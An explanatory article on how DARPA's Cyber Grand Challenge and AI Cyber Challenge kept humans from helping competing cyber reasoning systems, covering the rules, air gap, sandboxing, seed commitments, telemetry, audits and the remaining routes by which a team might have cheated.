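# The ban on human help in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge

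## What were the two contests, and what did "no human intervention" mean in them?

The Cyber Grand Challenge (2013 to 2016) and the AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025) were prize contests in computer security. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held them to find out whether software could find and repair security flaws in other software without human help. Each team built a machine to compete, which DARPA calls a cyber reasoning system (CRS). Once a CRS began to work for points, its makers had to leave it alone.

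### What a cyber reasoning system does

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an outsider can exploit, usually by sending input the programmers did not foresee. In a buffer overflow, a common textbook case, a program might reserve memory for 64 characters and then copy in a message without checking its length. A longer message overwrites neighbouring memory, which may crash the program or let the sender take control of it.

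DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out the steps of the later contest, and the earlier one was similar in outline. The competition's server sent the CRS a program, a deadline, tools for building and testing the program, and one or more harnesses, which are small programs that each test one part of a larger project by feeding it input. The CRS then searched for a flaw. To score for finding one, it had to submit a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that triggers the flaw. In 2025 this meant the exact bytes that crashed the program through a particular harness. The organisers' computers repeated the run and rejected the PoV if the crash did not recur.

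The next step was the patch, a change meant to remove the flaw while keeping the program working. The server applied each patch, rebuilt the program and ran its functional tests, because a patch can remove a flaw by breaking the feature that contains it. According to lkmidas (2025), who was on the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, a round involved only two pieces of software, the interface that sent out the tasks and the CRS that received them.

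Fuzzing and symbolic execution are two techniques for finding flaws. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. The better fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the program and vary it further. Symbolic execution replaces the actual input with unknowns, as in algebra, and works out which values would send the program down a given path. It can get through narrow checks, such as whether a message starts with an exact code, that random variation almost never passes. In *Mechanical Phish*, Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) describe how their team, Shellphish, combined the two techniques for the Cyber Grand Challenge.

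Large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text and code to produce more of both, came too late for that contest. A CRS can use one to point out a suspicious function, write an input that might trigger the flaw, or draft a patch. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the finalists' code and the organisers' records, found that five of the seven finalists in 2025 combined fuzzing with PoVs written by language models. The other two relied on fuzzing for their PoVs and used language models for supporting tasks.

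### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In October 2013, DARPA announced the Cyber Grand Challenge as the first tournament for fully automatic network defence systems (DARPA, 2013). It was modelled on capture the flag, a game in which security experts compete. Each team defends a computer running the same services as the other teams' computers. It looks for flaws in its own copy, repairs them, and uses what it has learned to break into the other teams' machines. A team that breaks in obtains a secret "flag", which it gives to the organisers as evidence. In another version of the game, called "Jeopardy", teams solve problems set by the organisers instead of attacking each other.

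The contest used both styles in turn. More than 100 teams started, according to DARPA's *CGC* programme page. LegitBS, which then ran the capture-the-flag game at the DEF CON hacker conference, counted 28 in the qualifying event of 3 June 2015. That event was Jeopardy-style, with 131 programs to work on in 24 hours and no opponents. The programs were compiled binaries, machine code without the human-readable source, and crashing one was enough to prove a flaw. Seven teams reached the final, and DARPA offered $750,000 to each finalist it was not already funding.

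The final event, on 4 August 2016 in Las Vegas, was much harder. The seven machines attacked one another over a network physically separated from all others (an air gap). Causing a crash was no longer enough, and a PoV was now a small attack program that had to work against a rival's copy. Each CRS also had to keep its own copies running, and it lost points for patches that slowed a program down. The event lasted nearly twelve hours according to DARPA's programme page, but ten according to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues.

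All the software was purpose-built. It ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA had stripped down to seven system calls (the requests a program makes of the operating system), compared with more than 300 in Linux. This spared the teams much tedious engineering, but it also made the contest software somewhat less like ordinary software. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing the 2016 machines to the self-driving cars in DARPA's first desert race, which would have fared badly in a city.

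### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA announced the successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2023 and ran it with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied models, computing credit or expertise. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) set the prizes at $29.5 million. Up to seven small businesses could win $1 million each before the main competition, and up to seven semifinalists could win $2 million each and a place in the final. The remaining $8.5 million was for the top three finalists.

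The semifinal, in August 2024, cut 42 teams to seven. The final had three unscored practice rounds between April and June 2025, then one scored round. DARPA scheduled the scored round to open on 26 June, and it was under way by 2 July, according to a post from that day by the finalist Trail of Bits, *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025). Zhang and colleagues report that the round lasted around 143 hours and gave each CRS $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model use to spend on 53 challenges. DARPA announced the winners at DEF CON on 8 August.

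These challenges came from real open-source projects in C and Java, including the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. In most of them, the organisers had planted vulnerabilities that imitated real ones. A CRS could also score with a zero-day, a real flaw that the project's maintainers did not know about. In a full scan, the CRS could look anywhere in a project. In a delta scan, it received a project plus one code change and had to find flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. The scored challenges included 16 full scans and 32 delta scans; the other five challenges came without harnesses and did not count. The organisers also sent out 13 SARIF reports, which present findings from static analysis (examining code without running it) in a standard file format. Five were wrong, and the CRS had to judge which.

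The table sets the two contests side by side, with figures from DARPA, LegitBS, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues.

| | Cyber Grand Challenge | AI Cyber Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Scored stages | Qualifying event, June 2015; final event, August 2016 | Semifinal, August 2024; final, summer 2025 |
| Teams | 28 in the qualifying event, 7 in the final event | 42 in the semifinal, 7 in the final |
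| Scored run in the last stage | 10 to 12 hours | About 143 hours |
| Top three prizes | $2 million, $1 million, $750,000 | $4 million, $3 million, $1.5 million |
| Target | Purpose-built compiled binaries | Real C and Java projects, most with planted flaws |
| Rivals | Attack and defend live | No contact during the run |

### Three periods of human involvement

People did a great deal in both contests, but the bans covered only the scored run, the period in which a CRS works for points and its makers cannot reach it. They did not cover preparation, which is everything before the run starts, or review, which is the checking of results afterwards. Human assistance here means any act by a person during the scored run that changes what a CRS does or submits.

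DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) state that "no human assistance is permitted during either event in any cyber reasoning processes", and give reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) and writing patches as examples. This left room for maintenance at the qualifying event. As Shoshitaishvili and colleagues recall, people could watch their cyber reasoning system (CRS) and restart it after a breakdown, as long as they learned nothing from the binaries and used nothing in them. In the final event, they could not do even that. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Event Information for Finalists* (2016) made attendance optional for teams because their machines were programmed to compete autonomously.

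The AI Cyber Challenge's general rules of March 2024 have no such sentence, so the ban has to be pieced together from the procedures. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) describes "an automated competition" and a CRS that processes its challenges automatically. In the 2025 final, DARPA withdrew the teams' access to their machines when a round opened. Competitors understood that human help was banned. Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC’s competition format* (2024), a summary written before the semifinal, states that a CRS may receive no human assistance while it is finding and patching vulnerabilities.

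Teams could work on their machines before the finals. Shellphish's dozen members put about three person-years into their machine for the 2016 final. Each CRS had to pass three technical trials before that final, and DARPA let the teams use handwritten patches and attacks in these trials because it had given them the trial programs in advance. In 2025, teams could not intervene during the practice rounds or the scored round, but after the practice rounds each team received its machine's records and could rebuild whatever had failed.

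People were involved again when the results were reviewed. In 2016 a verification team worked until 7 August, three days after the final event, before DARPA (2016) could officially name the third-place finisher. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers reserved the right to have people as well as programs re-examine submissions after a round, and at the semifinal they left patches for real, unplanted flaws to be judged after the event. Reviewers could decide whether a submission counted, but could not add one that the machine had failed to make.

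So the bans guaranteed that the machines ran for hours without human help. People had developed the machines' methods beforehand, usually over months, and the bans did not restrict that work.

### Why DARPA wanted machines alone

The first contest excluded human help mainly for the sake of speed. In its 2014 rules, DARPA described finding and fixing flaws as an "artisan process" in which a skilled analyst might spend weeks or months on one problem. Automatic defences such as intrusion detectors already existed, but they relied on signatures, patterns that a person had extracted from a known threat. DARPA wanted a system that would analyse unfamiliar software and produce that knowledge itself. Mike Walker, the programme manager who launched the contest, argued in a DARPA announcement that the only effective answer to the growing volume of attacks was a shift to "fully automated systems". The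 format of the final also favoured automation. In practice sessions on the real game server, five rounds took half an hour, so an analyst who stopped to read a binary properly would have missed several.

Walker wrote in *Machine vs. Machine*, a talk on the contest's first year, that the first generation of machines would be unable to compete meaningfully with expert analysts or defend working networks. He said the separate tournament was meant to let these prototypes compete only against each other. After the final event, he described its primary goal in a DARPA release (2016) as "clear proof of principle" that defence at machine speed and scale was possible. That was a fairly modest aim, since a machine could meet it and still lose to a good human team.

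By the second contest the emphasis had moved towards labour. DARPA pointed out in the 2024 rules that volunteers develop much of the open-source code on which power grids and telephone networks run, and its semifinal guide cites an estimate that a critical vulnerability takes an average of 205 days to fix. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, complained in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) that existing methods were slow, expensive and dependent on "a limited workforce". A tool that runs unattended does more to relieve a shortage of experts than one that needs an expert beside it. DARPA also wanted to learn what the AI companies' general-purpose language models could do, so it banned custom-trained ones from the semifinal.

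None of these statements compares a machine working alone with the same machine helped by an expert. In 2014 DARPA assumed that program-analysis tools, which it called "semi-automated", could assist human analysts. It asked the teams to improve these tools and combine them into a system that would work without the analyst.

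## How did the Cyber Grand Challenge keep people out?

Section 4 of the 2014 rules, a single paragraph headed "Full Automation Requirement", barred human assistance in both the qualifying event and the final event. A team that broke the ban faced disqualification and whatever further action federal law allowed. The wording is the same in the May version (DARPA, 2014) and the November version, so the ban had stood for a year by the time of the qualifying event.

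The paragraph in the rules is deliberately vague about enforcement. DARPA promised safeguards that it had yet to develop, and it refused in advance to tell any participant when or how it would inspect, or what its inspections could detect. It explained that sharing the methods might make them ineffective. It also gave an email address for reports of human interference. The secrecy makes sense, since a team that knew when DARPA would inspect could follow the rules until then. But it also means that nobody outside DARPA can judge from the rules how good the safeguards were, or whether DARPA used them.

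These secret safeguards mattered far more in 2015 than in 2016, because in 2015 the machines were not in DARPA's hands.

### The qualifying event

The qualifying event took place over the internet, so teams did not have to bring their machines anywhere. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) explains that DARPA put an encrypted package of programs online a few days beforehand for every team to download. Nobody could open it until DARPA published the key. According to DARPA's separate *Event FAQ*, teams could then upload patches and PoVs as often as they liked for 24 hours, and only the latest valid submission for each program counted.

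This stopped people from studying the programs early, but it did not show DARPA who was doing the work once the package was open. DARPA could see what a team had uploaded and when, but a patch written by hand might have looked much the same as one written by the machine. A few helpers could hardly have handled all 131 programs in a day, but help with a handful could have changed a team's rank.

To reach the final, a team therefore needed an accepted technical paper and a successful demonstration of its machine as well as a good score. The paper was due on 5 March 2015, three months before the qualifying event, and DARPA wanted only an overview of the team's tools and approach, not details of every algorithm. It promised to keep the papers private, even from the groups writing the challenge programs. A paper could persuade DARPA that a team had a workable design, but it could not prove that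 the design had produced the team's score.

The demonstration was a better test. After the event, DARPA staff would visit each leading team at a site in the United States, bringing a set of programs for its machine to analyse. A team that had relied on hand work in June would then have needed its machine to do the work while inspectors watched. But DARPA did not require all of a machine's hardware to be at the site, so inspectors could not necessarily see everything that contributed to the result. The rules also set no pass mark, and the demonstration only had to satisfy the DARPA team.

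DARPA also limited human preparation through its choice of programs. It scored both main events only on programs it had never released before, which ran on its own unusual operating system and used no known communication protocols. These constraints prevented anyone from storing a ready-made answer to a particular program. DARPA claimed they would also ensure that machines generated all the knowledge they used during an event, but that goes too far, because every machine carried its makers' knowledge of how to look for flaws.

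The organisers also had to withdraw their own help. At the first practice event, in December 2014, DARPA's staff corrected the formatting of a few PoVs by hand before scoring them. They told the teams that they would not do so again.

### Debugging during the qualifying event

Since the teams had access to their machines for the whole 24 hours, some were bound to want to fix something. One team wrote to DARPA to ask exactly what "human assistance in cyber reasoning processes" meant. The team listed nine situations, starting with a power failure and ending with a person finding a crash that the machine had missed. It thought the first three were acceptable and the last two were not, and was "very unsure" about the four in between.

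DARPA answered on 6 May 2015, four weeks before the event. It called the issue "clear-cut" and gave eleven worked examples. It defined a reasoning function as any function that interacts with the challenge programs and decides how to build patches and PoVs. It also borrowed the phrase "fruit of the poisonous tree", which American courts use for evidence derived from an illegal search. If a person reasoned about the contents of the package, the resulting knowledge was tainted, and anyone who had gained it, from any source, could not modify the machine.

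The table gives DARPA's rulings, with similar examples combined.

| What a person did during the event | DARPA's ruling |
|---|---|
| Restarted servers after a power failure, hardware failure or operating-system crash | Allowed |
| Started scripts by hand, fed the programs to the machine, or packaged its results for submission | Allowed |
| Split up a large recording of network traffic before giving it to the machine | Allowed |
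| Fixed a simple bug in the machine, such as a misnamed variable, and restarted it | Allowed if inspecting the machine's own code was enough; banned if the person studied the challenge programs to work out the fix |
| Changed the machine to cope with unexpected behaviour in a challenge program | Same condition as for a simple bug |
| Used a debugger to discover that the machine had missed a crash, then fixed the cause | Banned |
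| Tested an unreliable PoV against the challenge program and made it reliable | Banned |
| Found a crash by hand | Banned |

People could restart a machine that had stopped, and could even rewrite parts of it during the scored run, as long as they had learned nothing from the programs it was working on. DARPA expected some of them to do this. The day before the event, it acknowledged that one of its own tools failed on PoVs containing an empty message. It said a later release would fix this, and referred teams to its answer on debugging in the meantime.

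The distinction between maintaining a machine and reasoning for it is sensible but very hard to police. The same change to the same line of code could be legal or illegal, depending on how the programmer came to think of it. In DARPA's own example, people could read a crash dump, a record of a program's memory at the moment it failed, to find a bug in their machine, as long as they didn't pick up tainted knowledge in the process. But a machine that fails while analysing a program may well leave parts of that analysis in the dump, and only the person reading it knows what they took from it. Unless the secret inspections were very good, this part of the ban depended on the teams' honesty and their fear of disqualification.

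### From debugging breaks to full autonomy

Before adopting stricter rules for the final, DARPA invited public comment in September 2015 on its policy for "hands on debugging" and suggested four options.

One option DARPA suggested was to let a team disconnect its machine and debug it at any time. The machine would earn nothing while disconnected, and afterwards it could no longer score on any program DARPA had already released to it. A team that disconnected in the first second would therefore lose only one program, while a team that waited until the last minute, when every program was in play, could not score again. Another option was to schedule debugging breaks and replace all the old programs with new ones at each break. DARPA also suggested an opening period in which people could work freely on their machines to make sure they were running properly, after which the machines would be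 on their own. The strictest option was total autonomy from the start, in which nobody could correct even a catastrophic error.

Withdrawing the programs after each repair would have solved the main problem of the qualifying event. DARPA would not have needed to know what a programmer had seen, because the information would no longer have been useful. But the contest would have been more complicated, and a machine's score would have depended partly on when its makers chose to step in.

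In March 2016, DARPA held three Trials to check that the finalists' machines could play the game against a simulated opponent. A machine had to run a program without breaking it, protect a program from attack, and exploit a flaw in the opponent's copy. Because teams could enter handmade patches and attacks, the Trials were, according to DARPA, the only event in the contest that did not require automated program analysis. The Trials also included a small rehearsal of unattended play. According to DARPA, the simulation could begin at any point in a session, and attempts to connect to the game server failed until it did.

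DARPA also tolerated human help in practice matches against a system called Sparring Partner. One team said it had written code to text its members whenever a match began, and DARPA did not object when the team asked about semi-autonomous participation. Another team was preparing its machine for a final without repairs by running a program like Netflix's Chaos Monkey, which deliberately corrupted memory, shut down computers and stopped processes at random. DARPA assured the team that its poor practice results would not count against it. Because humans could help, a good record in the Trials or the practice matches is no evidence that a machine could play well alone.

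On 27 May 2016, ten weeks before the final event (CFE), DARPA announced its decision: "All rounds of CFE will be computed autonomously." It said it had considered the public comments and watched the Trials and practice matches, but did not explain why it had rejected the other options. Some teams had expected full autonomy to be required. By October 2015, one was already asking DARPA to recommend a way of meeting "the requirement for full autonomy", and DARPA declined.

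The decision made the ban much easier to enforce. Any contact between a team and its machine would be a violation, so referees no longer had to work out whether a programmer had tainted knowledge.

### Sealing the stage

DARPA also controlled the hardware for the final. Each machine ran on a supercomputer that DARPA supplied, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. The U.S. Department of Defense reported that 15 supercomputers were on the stage and that eight referees watched their output. The teams worked on their machines remotely until the last days.

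In its July 2016 document for finalists, DARPA explained how it would end that access. On 28 July it would begin moving the computers onto the stage at the Paris hotel in Las Vegas. It warned that it might not be able to reconnect the teams afterwards, so before the move each machine had to be able to start up "ready to compete". DARPA refused one finalist's request to specify the order in which its computers would power up. If all went well, teams would regain remote access for two days from 1 August.

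Access would end again at 15:00 Pacific time on 3 August, 18 hours before the start of the final, and would not resume until DARPA had verified the result. After the cut-off, DARPA would remove the cables that had carried the connection and certify the air gap. The *CFE Event Plan*, DARPA's instructions for the referees, states that the gap was meant to enforce the autonomy policy. Before certification, all wireless devices had to be removed from the area and staff had to disconnect the wired links to the outside.

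DARPA's *CFE Event Log* (2016), which the referees kept, records some of these steps. One member of the crew unplugged each team's cables to the game server and to its feed of network traffic, and a referee named Vidas verified it. The deputy director of the DARPA office in charge of the contest then cut the cable. The log gives the time of the cut as 18:45 UTC, which was 11:45 in Las Vegas, more than three hours before the planned cut-off. The most likely explanation is that the time was Eastern and was mislabelled as UTC. A later entry uses Eastern time, and 18:45 Eastern would be 15:45 in Las Vegas, soon after the planned cut-off.

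Once the machines were cut off, DARPA reserved the right to enter them in several competitions, only one of which would be the real final. It would not notify them when the real one began. DARPA did not give a reason, but a machine therefore had to treat every game as if it counted, then recover and be ready for another. The other competitions may never have taken place, since DARPA says that Walker and four colleagues decided unanimously on 3 August against any additional sparring.

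During the final, only the referees and the programme manager could cross the air gap, and they could not bring wireless devices. Members of Shellphish told their university, UC Santa Barbara, that there were also guards. The organisers had the electricians leave all the cabling on stage in plain view so spectators could see there were no hidden inputs.

The results still had to reach the commentators and the public record. DARPA planned to use a data diode, a link that carries information in only one direction. The diode seems to have been a robot that changed Blu-ray discs, which Communications of the ACM describes as the only data link out of the air gap. One advantage was that spectators could see the robot working. An ordinary network cable can carry messages both ways, and spectators can't see which way they are going.

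### Recovery without the team

The stage was sealed during the final. DARPA had warned in December 2015 that it would not replace computers that failed during the event, and that teams should design their machines accordingly. Only the programme manager could stop the game, and a hardware failure would not stop it automatically.

DARPA made one exception, for a failure that the programme manager judged catastrophic. Before the final, a team could hand in a sealed disc with a copy of its software and simple installation instructions. If its machine failed catastrophically, the referees would try to reinstall it from the disc without the team's help. DARPA warned that the attempt was more likely to fail if the instructions were hard to follow. A team that wanted to protect its secrets could encrypt the disc and reveal the passphrase only after such a failure, which would have been the only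 message a team could send during the run. At least three finalists, TECHx, CodeJitsu and Shellphish, submitted discs, according to the referees' log.

Referees could therefore still do maintenance during the final, but they could only restore a machine to the state in which its makers had left it, not repair a fault in its design. When Mayhem, the eventual winner, ran into trouble mid-game, its makers could not intervene.

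### Checks on the organisers

The air gap kept the teams away from their machines, but DARPA's staff still chose the programs, ran the game server and could stop play. Some of DARPA's precautions were meant to show that the organisers had not interfered, and these are the easiest for an outsider to check.

Most of the safeguards relied on cryptographic commitments. In a commitment, an organiser publishes a scrambled version of a document before an event and the means of checking it afterwards. Nobody can read the document in advance, and the organiser cannot change it later without being caught. Before the qualifying event, DARPA committed in this way to a list of programs that it would use only for diagnosis and leave out of the ranking. It later published the password and a short script that anyone can run to see that the list contains five programs. Without the commitment, competitors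 could have suspected DARPA of dropping programs on which a favoured team had done badly.

For the final, DARPA committed to an event plan instead of a fixed timetable. DARPA said the referees would consult the plan if anything threatened the event, such as a power cut, a coolant leak, overheating or a serious software fault. It promised to publish the full text afterwards so that people could check that the referees had not made up the plan as they went along. DARPA still kept the right to change the software the game ran on, including the core of the operating system, during the final if it saw a threat to the contest's integrity, but it ruled out changes to the scoring method.

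The most elaborate precaution concerned the random numbers that the game server used to decide when to test each program and to create the secret data that some attacks had to read from a rival's memory. Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can predict them all. A team that had the seed could have loaded the numbers into its machine before the doors closed, and the air gap would not have prevented this.

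DARPA therefore had all seven finalists help to make the seed. Each team sent in a phrase of its choice, and DARPA added one of its own. The calculation was

$$MS = H(n_1,p_1) \oplus H(n_2,p_2) \oplus \dots \oplus H(n_7,p_7) \oplus H(n_D,p_D)$$

Here $MS$ is the master seed, $n$ is a team's name, $p$ is its phrase, and $D$ stands for DARPA. $H$ is SHA-384, a standard function that turns any text into 384 bits that look random. $\oplus$ combines two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Changing any one phrase changes the seed unpredictably. Shellphish sent the pun "Shell we play a game?", and CodeJitsu sent hundreds of apparently random characters.

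DARPA published a commitment to its own phrase on 10 June 2016, a week before the teams' phrases were due, so it could not wait to see theirs and then pick a phrase that produced a seed it liked. The teams could not work out the seed because DARPA would keep its phrase secret until after the final. Once DARPA released it, anyone could repeat the calculation. The scheme proves that nobody chose the seed, but the teams still had to trust DARPA to keep it secret, because DARPA had all eight phrases from mid-June and could have calculated the seed seven weeks early and leaked it.

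### What outsiders can verify

DARPA published much of the evidence. In the 2014 rules, it promised to release everything the machines produced during the final, and DARPA (2016) announced the day after the event that it had released their code. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an online archive, holds the programs, submissions and scores from both events. Chris Eagle, who voted against additional sparring, pointed out in an email quoted by Auto (2017) that the files show which teams had working PoVs in each round. An outsider can therefore follow the game in detail and examine every patch, but cannot prove from the files that a machine made a patch without help.

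To accept that the contest kept people out, a reader has to believe that the air gap held. DARPA's own staff certified it, and the log describing it is also DARPA's. DARPA planned a certificate of autonomous operation, to be signed during the event by everyone who had built, hosted, refereed or managed the contest. It also invited competitors to sign. Their signatures would carry more weight than the staff's, because a losing team had a strong interest in exposing cheating.

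The teams were also the best independent witnesses. DARPA promised that no part of the game would run out of their sight, and they could watch from the start at 9 a.m. The public arrived at 3:30 p.m. and, from 5 to 8 p.m., watched a show with commentary and graphics that presented the game on a compressed timescale. According to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an interactive record of the final, the last of the 96 rounds ended at 6:13 p.m. Pacific time. By that record, the game lasted about nine and a quarter hours, a little less than the figures usually given.

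The evidence that humans stayed out is much stronger for the 2016 final than for the 2015 qualifying event. To cheat in the final, a team would have needed a hidden channel into a guarded stage or an accomplice among the referees, with six rival teams watching. In the qualifying event, a team would have needed only a person at a keyboard in its own office. DARPA did not publish its inspection methods or the technical papers, so outsiders can verify very little about who did the work in those 24 hours. The best public evidence is that the seven machines that qualified later competed on the sealed stage, although their makers had 14 months to improve them in between.

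## How did the AI Cyber Challenge keep people out?

In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA controlled who could access each machine and what the machine could connect to. It could not seal the machines off as it had in 2016, because they had to send requests to language models running on AI companies' computers. For the semifinal, teams handed over their software and the organisers ran it. For the final, each team set up its own machine on Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service, and lost access to it when the round opened.

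### The semifinal sandbox

Each semifinal team built its CRS inside a private copy of a template called the CRS Sandbox. The team had until 15 July 2024 to label one fixed version of its code with a tag, and the organisers collected that version. The semifinal began on 8 August, more than three weeks after the teams had handed over their software.

DARPA gave each CRS a cluster of three computers, each with 64 virtual processors, 256 gigabytes of memory and 2.4 terabytes of storage. The organisers automatically converted each team's configuration file into instructions for the cluster. A team could not add a forgotten step later, but it could catch such mistakes beforehand. According to the schedule DARPA published with the rules, a team could submit its CRS from 30 May to 8 July and check whether it solved the example challenges automatically.

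The semifinal machines had no internet access. Tasks and answers passed through an interface the organisers supplied. Requests to language models had to go through a proxy, a server that forwards requests and can log them. The proxy connected to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's AzureML service, and teams could use only the models on DARPA's list. DARPA said cutting off the internet would make the contest more reliable and harder to attack, and would ensure fairness. It did not mention human help, although the lack of internet access also made that much harder.

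DARPA's list of constraints for the semifinal doesn't include a time limit for each project or a cap on model spending. But all competitors had the same hardware, and DARPA scheduled four days for the whole event.

The sandbox kept out human help almost as well as the sealed stage had in 2016. Teams could not log in to the machines that the organisers started on their own cluster, and those machines could reach the outside world only through the organisers' proxy. But to run 42 teams' software this way, the organisers had to impose tight limits on all of it. Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers relaxed the limits for the final because they had only seven teams to manage.

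### Deployment and loss of access in the final

For the final, the organisers gave each team an Azure account with $100,000 to spend on development, and a separate account for each round. DARPA specified how teams had to transfer their machines into a round.

First, the team had to build its machine in the round's account with Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud computers from a written script. The machine had to be ready to receive tasks when the script finished. The team also had to document any extra settings so that the organisers could reproduce and validate the machine. This would have been much harder if people had assembled the machine by hand, since it might have depended on a step nobody had written down.

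Next, the organisers' server ran a health check by querying the machine to see whether it was running. The machine's status information also had to match a tagged release in the team's code repository, which was private but belonged to a group that the organisers managed. In principle, this tied the competing machine to a known version of its code. But the team's own software supplied the status information, so a dishonest team could have made it report any version. As a stronger safeguard, the organisers could rebuild the machine from the tagged code and check whether it behaved the same way.

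When the round opened, scheduled for 15:00 UTC on 26 June 2025, DARPA revoked the teams' access to the accounts in which their machines were running. Teams could work until the round started, whereas in 2016 they had lost access 18 hours before the start. After the round, they might have to wait up to seven days to regain access. DARPA wanted them to rely on the records it had collected during the round, which it would give them before restoring access.

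As in the 2016 final, the organisers no longer had to distinguish maintenance from reasoning, because nobody on a team could do either.

### What a running machine could reach

A machine in the final could connect only to the competition's server, the commercial language models that the organisers had approved, and whatever sites it needed to build and run the challenge software. It reached the competition's server through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that keeps traffic separate from the public internet. Teams could not use outside computing services or private interfaces unless the organisers had approved them. DARPA issued the first version of these procedures in March 2025 and revised the sections on networking and budgets on 6 June, less than three weeks before the scored round.

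The organisers also supplied the keys, which are passwords a machine uses to identify itself to a model company. A team therefore did not need its own account with OpenAI or Anthropic, where its members could have watched the machine's requests arrive. Custom models were allowed by this stage, but they had to run within Azure.

Each machine had to send the organisers telemetry, a running record of its activity. For language models, this meant the inputs and outputs, the number of requests and how long they took. DARPA wanted the data for running the round and for later research, and it encouraged teams to send more than the minimum. Teams did not receive their own data until after the round, so they could not use the telemetry to watch their machines live.

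Zhang and colleagues found that teams had uploaded their logs selectively, to avoid slowing their machines down, and that the entries did not always show the order of events. They treat the counts of text sent to and from the models as a lower bound. An auditor might therefore have found no record of a suspicious message that a machine had sent.

The budgets of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models were also caps. If a team exceeded either one, anything its machine submitted afterwards would not count. No team came close to the model cap, and five of the seven used less than a quarter of it. The winner, Team Atlanta, spent $73,900 on computing and $29,400 on models, while Lacrosse, in last place, spent $7,100 and about $600.

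DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides from the results announcement, gives the total as $359,000, including $82,000 for 1.9 million model requests. The team figures from Zhang and colleagues add up to slightly less, about $355,000 in total and $79,000 for model requests. The caps prevented a rich team from buying a better result, but they did little to keep people out, since a person's advice uses no cloud credits.

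### Audits and published code

DARPA's grounds for disqualification included a rule called "No Phoning Home". Software phones home when it contacts its makers without being told to. Under the rule, DARPA would treat any attempt to get around the network restrictions as malicious, in both the semifinal and the final. The rule does not mention people, but it covers the most likely way to involve them, which is for a machine to send a challenge to its makers and wait for their advice.

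The organisers planned to audit the results and submissions for compliance with both the written restrictions and what DARPA called the "underlying ethos of the competition". DARPA also said that the infrastructure team would deploy "various sensors", which it did not describe, and create records for auditing. As with the secret inspections of the first contest, outsiders cannot tell how likely an audit was to catch a cheat.

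Publishing the code gave outsiders more to examine. The March 2024 rules required every finalist to release its semifinal and final machines as open-source software within two weeks of the final. DARPA could disqualify a team that refused, and could release the code itself. The requirement did not cover commercial products or anything a team had owned before the contest began. DARPA's *Open Source Archive* now links to both machines from all seven finalists, the software that received their submissions, and the program that calculated scores from the logs.

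Anyone can therefore search a finalist's code for a hidden way of contacting its makers. A team that built one would have had to publish it for six rivals to read, or remove it and risk someone comparing the published code with the tagged version. That risk was a deterrent that did not depend on DARPA's inspectors. Outsiders cannot tell from the code alone what happened during the round. They also need the organisers' records, which were still awaiting public release when Zhang and colleagues wrote in February 2026.

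### How the wording changed after 2014

Version 5 of the AI Cyber Challenge rules, from March 2024, does not repeat DARPA's explicit 2014 ban on human help. It lists conduct that can lead to disqualification, including flooding a rival's network, tampering with the scoring, sabotage, intimidation, and building a machine for a purpose other than finding and fixing flaws. The list does not include helping a machine during the run, but DARPA kept a general right to disqualify anyone who violated "the spirit of the competition".

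The guides are not much more explicit. Both the semifinal guide and the June 2025 guide to the final require a CRS "capable of automatically processing" the challenges. Read strictly, this requires only that the machine be able to work alone, not that it receive no help. The semifinal guide's phrase "an automated competition" is no clearer, because DARPA used it to explain why the scoring should be mostly automated.

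DARPA may have stated the ban elsewhere. Trail of Bits based its January 2024 account of the ban on the rules and FAQs that DARPA had published by then, and warned that its summary was not authoritative. There was probably also a later version of the rules than version 5, because DARPA's 2025 guide refers teams to the rules for the official opening times of the rounds, which version 5 does not contain. A later version could have included an explicit ban.

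The lack of an explicit ban on human help made little practical difference while nobody could reach a machine, but it could have mattered in a dispute. Under the 2014 rules, DARPA could have disqualified a team simply because a person had helped. Under the 2025 guide, the clearest charge would have been that the team had evaded the network restrictions. If the help had come some other way, DARPA would have had to rely on the spirit of the competition.

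### Routes that remained for human help

The final had no air gap, so DARPA relied on software controls to keep people out. DARPA kept the challenges secret until the round began, so the machine would have had to send a challenge out before a person could send back help with a particular flaw. The table shows how this might have happened in principle. The controls are those in DARPA's guide and rules, and the weak points are inferences from how such systems generally work.

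| Possible route | Main controls | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| A team member logs in to the cloud account | DARPA revoked access when the round opened | Revoking access to an account does not remove a back door in the machine's own software |
| The machine contacts a team member over the internet | Restricted network; disqualification for phoning home | DARPA did not publish how it filtered the traffic |
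| A person poses as a language model | Approved commercial models only; no private interfaces | An accomplice at a model company could still have interfered |
| The machine and a team member exchange messages through a model account | Keys from the organisers; telemetry on model use | Team members may have kept copies of the keys |
| The machine and a team member exchange messages through a public site | Access only to sites needed for building and running the challenge software | Some sites that host software let any user post files |
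| An organiser helps a favoured team | Audits; published scoring software | The organisers ran the round and held most of the records |

The most obvious way to cheat would have been to connect a machine to a supposed language model that was really a human expert typing replies. The ban on private interfaces dealt with this well. DARPA also barred the model companies' employees from competing as part of their jobs, which made it less likely that a team would have an accomplice at one of them.

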